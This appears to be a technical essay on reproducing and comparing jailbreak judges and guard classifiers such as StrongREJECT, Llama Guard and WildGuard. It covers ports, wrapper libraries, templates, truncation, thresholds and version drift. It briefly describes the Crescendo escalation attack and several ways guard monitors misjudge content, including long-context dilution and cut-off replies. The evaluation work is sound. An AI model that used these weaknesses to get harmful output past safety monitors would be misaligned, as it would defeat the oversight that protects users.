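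The mistake is easy to make because the formula printed in the StrongREJECT paper has no subtraction either. Souly and colleagues mention the rescaling in the sentence before it, so someone who copies only the formula gets the port's version. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports the same omission in an equation and a slide from the thesis behind that study. If the thesis's code had followed the equation, every non-refusal would have scored at least 1, above the thesis's threshold of 0.5 for a successful attack. The thesis reports scores between 0 and 1, so the code probably did rescale.

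The Inspect Evals code may also rescale, since its documentation could be wrong. The page's changelog, which runs to February 2026, lists no change to the formula. A user can check by scoring one answer that the judge rated 1 on both scales and didn't mark as a refusal. The result will be 0 if the code rescales and 1 if it doesn't.

The port also uses a different dataset, with 324 prompts instead of the paper's 313. If the port includes all of the original prompts, the extra 11 can move an average on the original scale by at most 0.034, which is still more than the gap between A and B. The port's default judge is GPT-4o, while the paper uses GPT-4o-mini. Souly and colleagues explicitly allow other models, but the original accuracy checks don't cover a different judge, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out about its own choice of Qwen3.

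The port skips invalid replies, while the authors' package can take a list of judge models and try the next one when a reply is invalid. Trying another judge leaves fewer gaps but may mix verdicts from different judges in one average.

Even the authors' package has four judges with "StrongREJECT" in their descriptions: the rubric judge, the fine-tuned one, a version that also checks accuracy, and a version from the US and UK government institutes. All four return scores between 0 and 1, so a reader can't tell from the scale which one a paper used. A score of 2.5 would show that the scoring was different, unless someone had divided it by five.

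### Testing a port against the original

A conformance test checks whether a reimplementation gives the same verdicts as the authors' release on a fixed set of inputs. For a judge such as StrongREJECT, the test should check the scoring arithmetic separately from the model.

The team tests the arithmetic by feeding the same stored judge replies to both scoring programs. The scoring is deterministic, so the two programs should agree exactly after the team reverses any intended change of scale. The first four rows of the StrongREJECT table alone would expose the missing subtraction, because multiplying by a constant cannot turn 0, 1, 2.5 and 5 into 0, 0, 0.375 and 1.

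Looser checks could miss it. Apart from separating worthless answers from refusals, the port ranks individual responses in almost the same order as the original, so a rank correlation across responses could be close to perfect. Checking one model's average could miss it too. Dividing the port's scores by five gives model A an average of 0.40, the same as the original, because all of A's responses get either the lowest or the highest possible score. A contributor who tested only A would see the averages match and miss that model B gets 0.50 instead of 0.375.

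To test the judge itself, the team sends the same stored responses to the packaged judge and the port. Generating new responses for the port would mix changes in the tested model's behaviour with changes in the judge. The team then compares the verdicts one by one. Suppose both judges flag 60 of 200 responses, so that each reports an attack success rate of 30%:

| | Port: complied | Port: did not comply |
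|---|---|---|
| Packaged judge: complied | 40 | 20 |
| Packaged judge: did not comply | 20 | 120 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 responses, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two judges that each flagged 30% of the responses at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

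Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harmful responses are rare. If the packaged judge flags 2% of responses, a broken port that never flags anything agrees with it 98% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

The equal averages in this example could hide opposite rankings of two models. Suppose each model produced 100 of the responses, including 20 that both judges flag. If all of the port's extra flags fall on the first model and all of the packaged judge's extra flags fall on the second, the packaged judge flags 20% of the first model's responses and 40% of the second's, while the port flags 40% and 20%.

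In Souly and colleagues' results, the average scores from the StrongREJECT rubric judge and the HarmBench classifier differed by only about 0.001 across the 1,361 responses. Yet on the responses that people rated as at least partly harmful, the rubric judge was off by 0.196 on average and HarmBench by 0.239, so the two must have scored many individual responses differently. A test that compared only the overall averages would have accepted HarmBench as a faithful port of StrongREJECT.

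The team should decide before it sees the results how much disagreement to accept, or it will be tempted to choose a limit that the port meets. It could start by running the packaged judge twice on the same responses. If the judge's kappa with itself is 0.95, the team shouldn't demand 0.99 from the port. It might then require a kappa of at least 0.90 and a difference of no more than two percentage points in any tested model's rate.

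Those numbers are illustrative, and the right limit depends on the comparison. In the first section's example, a port that may shift a rate by three points can still separate model A (30%) from the others, but it can't rank B (12%) and C (14%).

The test set needs to be reasonably large. If a port disagrees with the original on 1% of responses, a test with 50 random responses has a 61% chance of finding no disagreement, and a test with 300 has a 5% chance. The set should also include difficult cases, such as very long answers, malformed judge replies and scores exactly at the threshold. Cost is rarely an obstacle for a prompted judge. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts, more than 3,700 responses, for less than a dollar.

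A port can disagree with the reference code because the reference code is wrong. A port of Llama Guard 2 with the correct template would have failed a conformance test against the faulty Hugging Face example on the day of release. The team that wrote the port could then have kept its version and documented the deviation.

The test does require someone to get the authors' release running, which can involve installation problems, but only once for each version. If they publish the stored responses with the original verdicts, anyone who later writes or changes a port can test it without reinstalling the old software.

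## The case for a shared wrapper library

A wrapper library is a compromise between running the official release and porting it. It runs the authors' weights, keeps their prompts and code where possible, and standardises only how the detectors are called and how their results are returned. A team can run all its detectors from one program without rebuilding any of them.

### JudgeZoo

LLM-QC's *JudgeZoo* (2025) is a Python library of judges that grade chatbot responses. It accompanies the jailbreak toolbox AdversariaLLM but also works without it. According to *AdversariaLLM*, researchers rarely adopted earlier jailbreak frameworks because they kept building their own repositories, and judging looked like the part they were most likely to share.

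The library's README lists 14 judges. Eight are fine-tuned models, including WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's smaller judge. Five, including StrongREJECT's rubric judge, send a grading prompt to a general model. The last, BestOfN, takes another judge and adds rules for catching false positives.

Every judge returns a number from 0 to 1 called "p_harmful", along with any other outputs the original had. In the README's WildGuard example, the response scores 0.95 for harm, the request scores 0.98, and the probability of a refusal is 0.02. Some judges give a grade, which the library converts to the same scale, so "p_harmful" isn't always a probability. In another example, a judge's rating of 1 becomes 0.0 because it is the lowest grade, not because the judge was certain the response was harmless. The library also returns the original grade, so a user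 can check the conversion, which would quickly expose a mistake like the missing subtraction in StrongREJECT's documented port.

LLM-QC uses the original authors' code "wherever possible", though the README doesn't mark the exceptions. For prompted judges, the library prints a warning when the general model differs from the one in the original paper. In the README's example, the IntentionAnalysis judge runs on gpt-4o instead of the original gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The sample code doesn't name a model, so the library apparently uses gpt-4o by default.

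Printing a warning when substituting another model is reasonable, because a provider may have withdrawn the original and a library that refused to run would be useless. But only the person running the evaluation sees the warning, so readers of the resulting paper won't know about the substitution unless its authors mention it.

### any-guardrail's record of prompts

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail covers a wider range of detectors. Its catalogue, *Guardrails*, has 40 entries, including detectors for personal data and for claims that a source document doesn't support. Mozilla.ai explains in *Introducing any-guardrail* that most guardrail models need their own code before, during and after inference, which makes it hard to find out which one suits a given use.

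According to its README, *any-guardrail* lets users swap detectors. To make this possible, every detector returns the same record, described on the *Types* page. The record has ten fields, including a verdict, an explanation, a risk score, a list of harm categories and the detector's raw output. Only the verdict is always filled in, so a detector that produces no risk score leaves that field empty.

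The library also has a registry of prompts, which users can read without loading a model. According to the *Prompts* page, the registry labels each prompt "author" if it comes from the detector's authors and "adapted" if Mozilla.ai changed or wrote it. Prompts taken from a model card also link to the source.

Some adaptation is hard to avoid because the wrapper has to find the verdict in the model's reply. For *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the wrapper appends an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

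*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with features that an adaptation can remove. The detector checks a conversation against rules the user has written and answers PASS or FAIL. The caller chooses whether it reasons before answering or answers immediately by putting a tag at the start of the detector's output. It can also explain its verdict afterwards.

Mozilla.ai's *Prompt & Content Catalog* prints both versions of the system prompt. In the authors' version, the output format includes optional reasoning before the answer and an optional explanation after it. The adapted default removes both, leaving only the answer. But it keeps an earlier instruction to give reasons if a reasoning or explanation tag is present, even though the required format no longer contains those tags.

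The change may not matter much for accuracy. Hoover and colleagues found that the two modes differed by only 1.3 points in F1, although they measured both with their own prompt. The change matters more to a user who wants to know which rule the chatbot broke, because the default no longer shows the model where to put an explanation.

The catalogue includes other adapted defaults, and the changes vary a lot in size:

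| Detector | Difference between the default and the authors' prompt |
|---|---|
| GLIDER | Adds a missing "be" to the output instructions |
| Prometheus | Adds "Feedback:" to the start of the required answer format |
| DynaGuard | Removes the optional reasoning and explanation blocks |
| PolyGuard | Removes the list of 14 harm categories |

PolyGuard's default prompt still contains the instruction to identify violations of a policy "with the below categories", but no categories follow. The model may have learned the categories in training, so its verdicts could stay much the same, but confirming this would require running both prompts. All four defaults have the label "adapted", so a user can't tell from the label whether Mozilla.ai corrected a typo or deleted the taxonomy. The catalogue prints the full texts, though, so a user can compare them in a few minutes.

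The library includes the authors' prompts for DynaGuard and PolyGuard for reference only, and raises an error if a user selects one by name. Mozilla.ai explains that these prompts use different placeholders or output formats from those the wrapper expects. Users can still copy the text and pass it in as their own prompt, but they must then check that the wrapper can read the replies. The version closest to the published detector therefore takes more work to run than the adapted one.

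Even the label "author" can be ambiguous. The DynaGuard prompt labeled "author" comes from the project's code repository, but the sample program in the *DynaGuard 8B* model card uses different wording. The phrase "the authors' prompt" in a paper could refer to either.

A separate registry holds policies, criteria and rubrics that detectors' authors have published. Automated tests check that Mozilla.ai's copies for Granite Guardian and Flow Judge stay byte-identical to the live originals. If IBM changed one comma in Granite Guardian's definition of harm, the test would fail. Mozilla.ai copied the published texts for ShieldGemma and Prometheus verbatim but doesn't describe a similar test for them.

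The registry leaves out detectors such as Llama Guard, whose prompt is stored in the model's own chat template. Mozilla.ai excludes them because the library has no text of its own to catalogue. But Llama Guard 2's fault was in such a template, so a registry of this design would not have recorded the fix.

### What the common format loses

The any-guardrail library omits WildGuard's score as well as Llama Guard's. According to its *wild guard* page, this is because WildGuard produces yes-or-no verdicts, not a calibrated probability of risk. (A detector is calibrated if about 70% of the texts it gives a 0.7 probability of harm are harmful.) The library's *Taxonomy* page applies the same reasoning to other detectors that produce only a verdict or a category.

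JudgeZoo returns the probabilities for WildGuard, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) extracts them from both WildGuard and Llama Guard. The paper's results give some support to Mozilla.ai's caution, because they make at least Llama Guard's probabilities doubtful as estimates of risk. Llama Guard assigned a 75.5% probability of "safe" to a prompt containing only a space, and 18.2% to one containing only the word "unsafe". WildGuard assigned 99.5% and 92.0% to the same prompts.

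But a poorly calibrated score can still put texts in roughly the right order, and a user can choose a threshold that suits their tolerance for false alarms. Researchers also need the scores to measure calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards partly by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a detector flags a harmless text with a probability of 0.51, the squared error is 0.26, and at 0.99 it is 0.98. A wrapper that returns only verdicts reports both as the same false alarm. *Safety Reconstructed* finds that WildGuard classifies well but that its probabilities are less reliable, which verdicts alone could not show.

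The missing scores also make it harder to combine any-guardrail with other shared tools. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) standardises the test data instead of the detectors. It converts 40 datasets to one format, and the user supplies a function that returns the probability that each conversation is unsafe. If the user connected any-guardrail's Llama Guard, that function would have to return 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe".

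F1 and recall, GuardBench's default metrics, would be unaffected, but the area under the precision-recall curve could be badly wrong. Take the detector in the first section, which caught 40 of 50 harmful responses and raised 20 false alarms on 150 harmless ones. The area computed from its bare verdicts is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.58. If the underlying scores ranked every harmful response above every harmless one on each side of the threshold, the area would be 0.94.

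GuardBench has had a modest reception, with nine GitHub stars and 30 downloads in a month, according to the ecosyste.ms directory. An update in October 2025 added four datasets and let users choose the metrics. According to the page for release 1.0.0, the provided scripts could reproduce every result on the project's leaderboard, but Bassani later commented out this sentence in the README.

A common format can exclude whole models too. According to any-guardrail's *Llama Guard* page, Mozilla.ai deliberately doesn't support Llama Guard 4, which accepts images as well as text, because the model needs two image-processing packages that any-guardrail doesn't install and the wrapper accepts only text. These are fair reasons for a small team to leave it out, but researchers who only want to classify text can't use the model through any-guardrail either, although JudgeZoo does include it.

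Multi-turn conversations are another problem because many of JudgeZoo's judges can grade only one request and one reply. For these judges, the library keeps the first user message and the last reply and drops everything in between. This works badly for Crescendo, an attack in AdversariaLLM that escalates step by step from the tested model's own replies. If the first message asks about the history of forgery and the last reply explains how to forge a passport, the judge grades the passport instructions as an answer to a history question. The user can avoid this by passing a two-message conversation with the attack's real goal and the last reply.

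The any-guardrail wrapper for Llama Guard accepts only one prompt and one reply, so the caller has to cut longer conversations to fit. It also processes inputs one at a time, which is slow but avoids the padding faults that Beyer and colleagues found in batches.

### One field, two questions

Some of the information still in the record is easy to misread, such as the "valid" field that any-guardrail's Llama Guard and WildGuard wrappers both use for their results. When given a prompt and a reply, the Llama Guard wrapper classifies the reply, while the WildGuard wrapper rejects the exchange if either the prompt or the reply is harmful.

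Suppose a chatbot receives 200 harmful requests, complies with 50 and refuses the rest, and neither detector makes errors. An evaluator who counts rejections will get an attack success rate of 25% from Llama Guard but 100% from WildGuard, because the WildGuard wrapper rejects every harmful request, even when the chatbot refuses it. The correct figure for WildGuard is in the list of categories, under "harmful_response". Mozilla.ai documents this rule, which makes sense for a filter that should stop harmful requests. But an evaluator who relied on the promise that detectors can be swapped would get a meaningless attack success rate.

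The two wrappers also treat unreadable output in opposite ways, even though they report results in the same standardised field. The Llama Guard wrapper counts a garbled reply as safe, while the WildGuard wrapper counts it as unsafe and records that parsing failed.

Two papers that report "Llama Guard 3, default settings" could also have used different models. The licence details on any-guardrail's Llama Guard page imply that its default is the 1-billion-parameter version, while JudgeZoo's table lists the 8-billion-parameter version.

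### What the third party adds

Defenders can claim that wrappers avoid the errors of ports and the trouble of installing official releases. The claim about ports is mostly right for fine-tuned guards, because a wrapper keeps the trained weights. The remaining errors are in the wrapper's prompts and parsing rules, which users can inspect.

The claim about installation is weaker. Llama Guard 4 is missing from any-guardrail partly because of the packages it needs, and this problem will recur in a library with 40 detectors. The wrapper may also use different inference software from the official package. WildGuard's package runs on vLLM by default, while any-guardrail loads the same weights through Hugging Face's library.

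A wrapper also adds third-party software, which can change or contain mistakes. Its documentation can be wrong even if the code is right. JudgeZoo's table lists the HarmBench judge as a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, but *ExpGuard* names the HarmBench classifiers as HarmBench-Llama and HarmBench-Mistral. IntentionAnalysis, the judge in JudgeZoo's sample warning, is missing from the table.

An evaluator therefore has to record the wrapper's version as well as the model's. The usage field in any-guardrail's common record holds the model's name, the time taken and the number of tokens, but not the library version, prompt version or model revision. Mozilla.ai labels its own benchmark results with the version of any-guardrail that produced them, 0.7.4, but it gives the revision of every dataset for Llama Guard and WildGuard as "unspecified".

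Each new version also needs testing. The byte-by-byte comparison would catch changes to the wording of some criteria but not changes to the parser. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the project's automated tests never run the benchmark program, probably because it has to load large models. Other tests may catch some errors, but an evaluator who needs the published detector's verdicts should run a conformance test against the authors' release.

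One team can run that test for every user of the library. But, as with a shared port, an undetected error would reach every study that uses the library, and their results would agree. Saving the raw output limits the damage. The Llama Guard wrapper returns the model's full reply in its explanation field, so researchers who keep that field can correct their verdicts without running the model again if someone later finds a parsing error. An error in the prompt would still require a new run.

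## How much the interface around the model changes the result

A detector's interface contract specifies its input and output, including the template, roles, categories, decoding settings, output format and threshold. How much a port, a wrapper or a changed setting alters the detector's results depends on this contract. Breaking the contract rarely causes an error message, because a language model returns output for almost any text. In published tests, interface changes have moved results by from one percentage point to more than twenty.

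### Seven templates, five guards

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), in which five guard models classified the same 1,445 prompts under seven templates. Six templates followed the formats of particular guards, and the seventh was short and generic. The table shows the percentage of prompts each guard classified correctly.

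| Guard | Own template | Best of seven | Worst of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 85.8 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.1 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 60.4 | 61.1 | 54.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 63.2 | 69.3 | 48.6 | 20.7 |

No guard did best with its own template, and Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian did worst with theirs, though by tiny margins. Young's main experiment covered the same guards and prompts, and its scores differ from the own-template scores by up to 0.8 points. If both experiments used the same templates, repeating the test can change a score almost as much as switching Qwen3Guard's template does. So the native template probably doesn't harm these two guards, but they seem to work about as well without it.

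ShieldGemma's accuracy varied across templates by about 300 prompts, far too many to be explained by chance. But the better templates may have raised accuracy just by making the guard flag more prompts, without making it any better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A guard should flag 935 of the 1,445 prompts, so a program that flagged everything would score 64.7%, more than ShieldGemma scored with its own template.

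Some of the low scores may come from running the guards in ways that don't match their specified interfaces. Young sampled their outputs at a temperature of 0.1 with a limit of 128 tokens, then extracted the verdicts with a parser that combined rules for several output formats with a keyword search. The parser couldn't read 13–21% of Nemotron's outputs. Young's definition of accuracy implies that unreadable outputs count as wrong. If so, a score of 60% means that 69% of the readable verdicts were right if 13% of outputs were unreadable, or 76% if 21% were. Parsing failures could therefore explain part of the gap between Nemotron and Qwen3Guard.

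The templates themselves may also differ from the official ones. Prompt Guard 2, for example, needs no template, so Young presumably wrote the one named after Prompt Guard. The study describes its prompts as "model-specific system prompts designed to elicit safety classifications", so some guards may have received their instructions in a different place than their developers prescribe. Nemotron replied to 13.6% of prompts as a chatbot would, without giving a verdict. Young suspects that its safety training wasn't robust enough, but a wrong template could also be the cause, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment is good evidence that some guards depend on their template much more than others, but weaker evidence of how well any of them works when set up as its developers intended.

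Even published instructions can be difficult to follow exactly. Meta's page for Llama Guard 3 gives a template and a worked example whose wording differs slightly. In the template, the model is told to assess "ONLY THE LAST" User or Agent, while the example adds the word "message". The page also lists an end-of-turn marker that the template doesn't use. These differences are probably harmless for most texts, but the template fault in Llama Guard 2 was enough to make the model classify advice about Linux as a violent crime.

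### Roles and categories

A common shortcut is to pass Llama Guard the whole conversation every time, which breaks Meta's rule that the prompt for checking the user's message must leave out the AI's reply. Suppose two chatbots get the same harmful request, and one refuses while the other complies. If the prompt for checking the request includes the reply, Llama Guard could return different verdicts on identical requests. The number of harmful requests it catches would then depend partly on the chatbot.

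The role names matter too. Llama Guard's prompt labels the speakers in the conversation "User" and "Agent", while the chat format around the prompt uses "user" and "assistant". If a port labels the replies "Assistant", the instruction to assess the last "Agent" message no longer refers to any message in the conversation. The model will still return a verdict, which may be correct, but the original test results don't cover this case.

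Even with the right prompt, the request can influence the verdict on the reply. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* replaced each reply to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests with a single space. A blank reply can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe request and 16.4% after an unsafe one. If such a guard served as a judge, it would count many empty replies as successful attacks.

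*Safety Reconstructed* reports a related test in which changing only the prompt changed the verdict on the response in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards. Guards with separate templates for prompts and responses largely avoided the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the blank-reply experiment, since Llama Guard has separate templates. Perhaps a guard relies on the request mainly when the reply contains nothing to assess.

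The category list defines what counts as unsafe. Meta's default list for Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories. A fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, is available only for the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama Guard 4 includes all 14 by default, and Meta calls it a drop-in replacement for the 8- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. Someone who replaces the 11-billion-parameter version and uses each model's default list will therefore start checking for code interpreter abuse as well.

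Meta also allows users to list only the category names or to add a full description of each, so two evaluators can follow its instructions and still send prompts that differ by hundreds of words. The names don't always make clear what the categories cover. "Specialized Advice" covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a correct answer about the dose of a prescription drug arguably violates it. If the test set labels this answer harmless, flagging it would count as a false positive, even though the guard applied its category correctly. Removing the category would fix the mismatch, but the evaluator would then be testing a modified guard.

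Category codes aren't standard across detectors. S7 means a privacy violation in Llama Guard 3, but sexual content involving minors in NVIDIA's NemoGuard, according to the category list printed by Hoover and colleagues. If a wrapper returns codes without their names, someone could seriously misread the results.

Users can add their own categories, but the guard may not handle them well. Hoover and colleagues compared their DynaGuard with Llama Guard 3 on conversations where a chatbot had to obey a company's rules, such as using no more than three sentences. They put the rules in a new category called "Policy Violations" and asked the guard to assess all the Agent's messages instead of only the last one. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1% on this test, compared with an average of 72.1% on six safety benchmarks.

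Both changes were reasonable, since Meta permits custom categories and a chatbot could break a rule at any point in the conversation. But they made the task very different from the one Llama Guard was trained on, so the 13.1% measures how well the model adapts to a new task. It would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how well the model detects harmful content.

### Texts that don't fit

According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models have a window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so a program has to cut or split longer texts. Cutting the start of a conversation removes context, and cutting the end removes the most recent content, which is often the reply being assessed.

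*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a case where truncation removes the text the detector should check. The default text encoder ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. The test used HaluBench, a benchmark for spotting answers that a source passage doesn't support. Each input contains the passage first, then the question and the answer. The limit cuts off the question and answer in more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens and in all longer ones, leaving the encoder with only the passage. Putting the answer first would keep more of it within the limit but would also change the format of the test.

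A common alternative is to split the text into overlapping windows and check each one. This avoids gaps but changes the error rates. A text of 2,560 tokens needs four 1,024-token windows starting 512 tokens apart. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless windows, and the program flags the whole text if it flags any window. If the errors were independent, the program would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%, of harmless texts of this length. Neighbouring windows share half their content, so the real rate would probably be between 5% and 19%. An evaluator who uses windows therefore can't quote the false positive rate that the authors measured on short texts.

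In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guards on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Recall on unsafe texts fell by more than 50% on average as the inputs grew. They attribute the fall to dilution (the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the text) rather than to length itself. *Safety Reconstructed* found that several guards did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long prompt. Whether an evaluator sends the whole conversation or only the last exchange can therefore change the verdict, even when both fit in the guard's context window.

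### Sampling and token limits

Most guards give their verdict in the first few tokens, so the decoding settings matter mainly for borderline texts. If p is the probability of "unsafe" and the only alternative is "safe", sampling at temperature T turns the odds p / (1 − p) into:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely word. The table shows how often a guard would flag the same text at four settings.

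| Probability of "unsafe" | Sampling off | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | 12% | 42% | 45% |
| 0.30 | Never | 0.02% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.10 | Never | Almost never | 2.5% | 10% |

Young's temperature of 0.1 is therefore close to turning sampling off, except for texts very near the threshold. Hoover and colleagues used each model's documented settings where these existed, and otherwise a temperature of 0.6, at which sampling has a larger effect. How many texts sampling affects depends on the guard. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one test set with at least 90% confidence. For those predictions, sampling at 0.6 would change the verdict in at most 2.5% of runs.

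A low limit on output length can cut off the only answer a judge needs. Ten tokens are enough for Llama Guard's "unsafe" and a category code, but the same limit could cut off the last of WildGuard's three answers, which is whether the response is harmful. A harness that applies one limit to every guard should set it by the longest expected output, which may be hundreds of tokens for a guard that reasons before answering.

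### Missing fields and unreadable verdicts

NemoGuard returns its verdict as JSON, a text format with named fields. When Hoover and colleagues tried to reproduce its published results, they matched every score except the F1 on WildGuard's test set, where they measured 64.5% instead of 77.5%. They found that some outputs had a "User Safety" field but no "Response Safety" field.

The missing fields may not explain the whole gap, especially as this score varied a lot between runs. If NemoGuard's precision and recall were both 77.5%, and the program counted a missing field as "safe", the field would have to be missing at random from about 29% of outputs to lower the F1 to 64.5%. Hoover and colleagues say only that "a number of" outputs lacked the field.

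Their prompt may have contributed to the problem. The version they print first asks for ratings of both the user's message and the agent's response, but its output format includes only "Response Safety" and the categories. If they used this version on WildGuard's test set, NemoGuard received conflicting instructions about what to return. Someone who saw only the score would probably have concluded that NemoGuard was weaker than advertised.

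Evaluators also have to decide what to do with outputs they can't read, and the decision can easily matter more than the choice of template. Take an invented guard that classifies 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe texts | 10 | 85 | 5 |

There are three common ways to score the 25 unreadable outputs:

| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
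|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.778 |
| Count as unsafe | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.150 | 0.878 |
| Drop | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 0.875 |

The F1 is 0.78 under the first rule and about 0.88 under the other two, although the model and its outputs are the same. Counting unreadable outputs as unsafe works well here because most of them come from unsafe texts. It also raises the false positive rate by half, but this has little effect on the F1.

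Only the first two rules are realistic for a filter, which has to either block a text or let it through. The third rule measures how a guard would perform if it never failed to answer. This can still be useful to a developer who expects to fix the parser, but a paper that reports it should also give the number of dropped texts.

Inspect treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. Its built-in graders leave a judge's unreadable verdict out of the average, but its pattern-matching scorers count a wrongly formatted answer from the model under test as incorrect. Under these scorers, the invented guard's accuracy would be 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. Dropping its unreadable verdicts, as Inspect does for a judge, would give 155 out of 175, or 88.6%.

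A guard needs to return a readable verdict, so an unreadable one should count as an error when the guard is being tested, but it should not count against a chatbot that the guard is judging. An accuracy figure from one role therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

Inspect's count of unscored samples can miss judge failures when an evaluation runs each sample several times. If the judge marks one attempt as correct and returns an unreadable verdict on another, the default averaging gives the sample a score of 1.0 and counts it as fully scored. The log keeps the results for each attempt, so an evaluator can count the failures there.

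### Scores and thresholds

Applying a threshold requires a score, and a guard that outputs words can be scored in more than one way. Meta uses the probability of the first output token. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* uses only the probabilities of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.20, and spreads the other 0.50 over unrelated words. Meta's method gives a score of 0.30 and rescaling gives 0.60, so only the rescaled score is above a threshold of 0.5.

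Rescaling also produces a verdict for every text, even when the guard's written output would have been unreadable. A team that parses the written output could therefore report parsing failures that a team using rescaling never sees, even if both use the same weights, template and threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 suits some guards much better than others. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the F1 at 0.5 and the AUPRC, which covers all thresholds. Across six test sets, WildGuard averages an F1 of 84.8% and an AUPRC of 92.7%, while ShieldGemma 2B averages 35.3% and 77.3%. On SafeRLHF, one of these sets, ShieldGemma's AUPRC is 90.9% but its F1 is only 26.2%. If all its flags there were correct, this F1 would mean that it caught just 15% of the harmful responses. ShieldGemma ranks the responses well, so a lower threshold would catch many more of the harmful ones.

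This may be why ShieldGemma was so sensitive in Young's test. If many harmful texts score a little below 0.5, a template that raises every score slightly will change a lot of verdicts. It would change few verdicts from a guard whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. This may describe Qwen3Guard, which *Safety Reconstructed* found to be overconfident. Overconfidence is a fault, but it might make a guard easier to port. Young's accuracy figures aren't enough to test this explanation, but it could be tested by comparing the scores of the same texts under two templates.

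Authors sometimes get their own operating point wrong. DonkeyRail is a public classifier that looks for injected instructions by measuring how much of an AI agent's reply overlaps with the documents it retrieved. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructed all 21 available configurations, which cover three types of classifier with seven combinations of overlap measures each. In every configuration, the published true and false positive rates came from interpolating the ROC curve instead of applying the threshold.

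An ROC curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. The rates change only when the threshold passes a text's score, so a finite test set gives a finite number of points. A threshold of 0.5 usually falls between two of these points. DonkeyRail's code drew a straight line between them and read off the rates at 0.5, although the actual rates stay constant between scores and jump at each one.

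The error is largest when there are few distinct scores. One configuration makes a single yes-or-no split on one overlap measure, so it can give only two scores, one low and one high. Of 1,500 harmless texts, 23 got the high score. The false positive rate is therefore 1.5% with the threshold at the high score and 100% with it at the low score. Since 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores, the interpolation gave a rate about halfway between those two rates, and the published figure was 50.0%. Applying the threshold of 0.5 would flag only the 23 texts.

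With finer scores, the error can be small. In a configuration that combines all three overlap measures, the false positive rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9% after the correction. Direct counting changed the false positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations, and at least one of the two rates in all 21. The area under the ROC curve didn't change, because it depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

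A team that ported the two-score configuration correctly would have measured a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared it with the published 50.0%, and probably looked for a bug in its own code. Running the authors' evaluation code instead would have reproduced the published figure exactly, including the error. A conformance test would have shown that the port was faithful and that the authors had miscalculated the rate.

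## Which route changes more over time

Version drift is a change in a detector's verdicts on the same text caused by a change in a model, template, library or service. The amount to expect depends mostly on who holds the weights, and less on whether the evaluator runs the authors' detector or a reimplementation. A company that hosts a detector can replace it at any time, and its customers usually can't go back to the old version. Weights on the evaluator's own disk stay the same, although the software around them may change.

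### Perspective's moving scores

The best measurements of drift come from Perspective, the Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Its users have never been able to choose a model version. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used the service to rescore texts from earlier studies and compared the new scores with the published ones. Since the texts were identical, any difference had to come from the service.

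Gehman and colleagues scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts before September 2020, and 21,744 had a toxicity score above 0.5. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a drop of 46% (the paper reporting the rescoring prints 49%). Just 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of these changes were corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The largest increases were mostly for prompts with swear words that the older version had missed. The newer Perspective was therefore probably the better detector, but a toxicity rate measured with it wasn't comparable with one from 2020.

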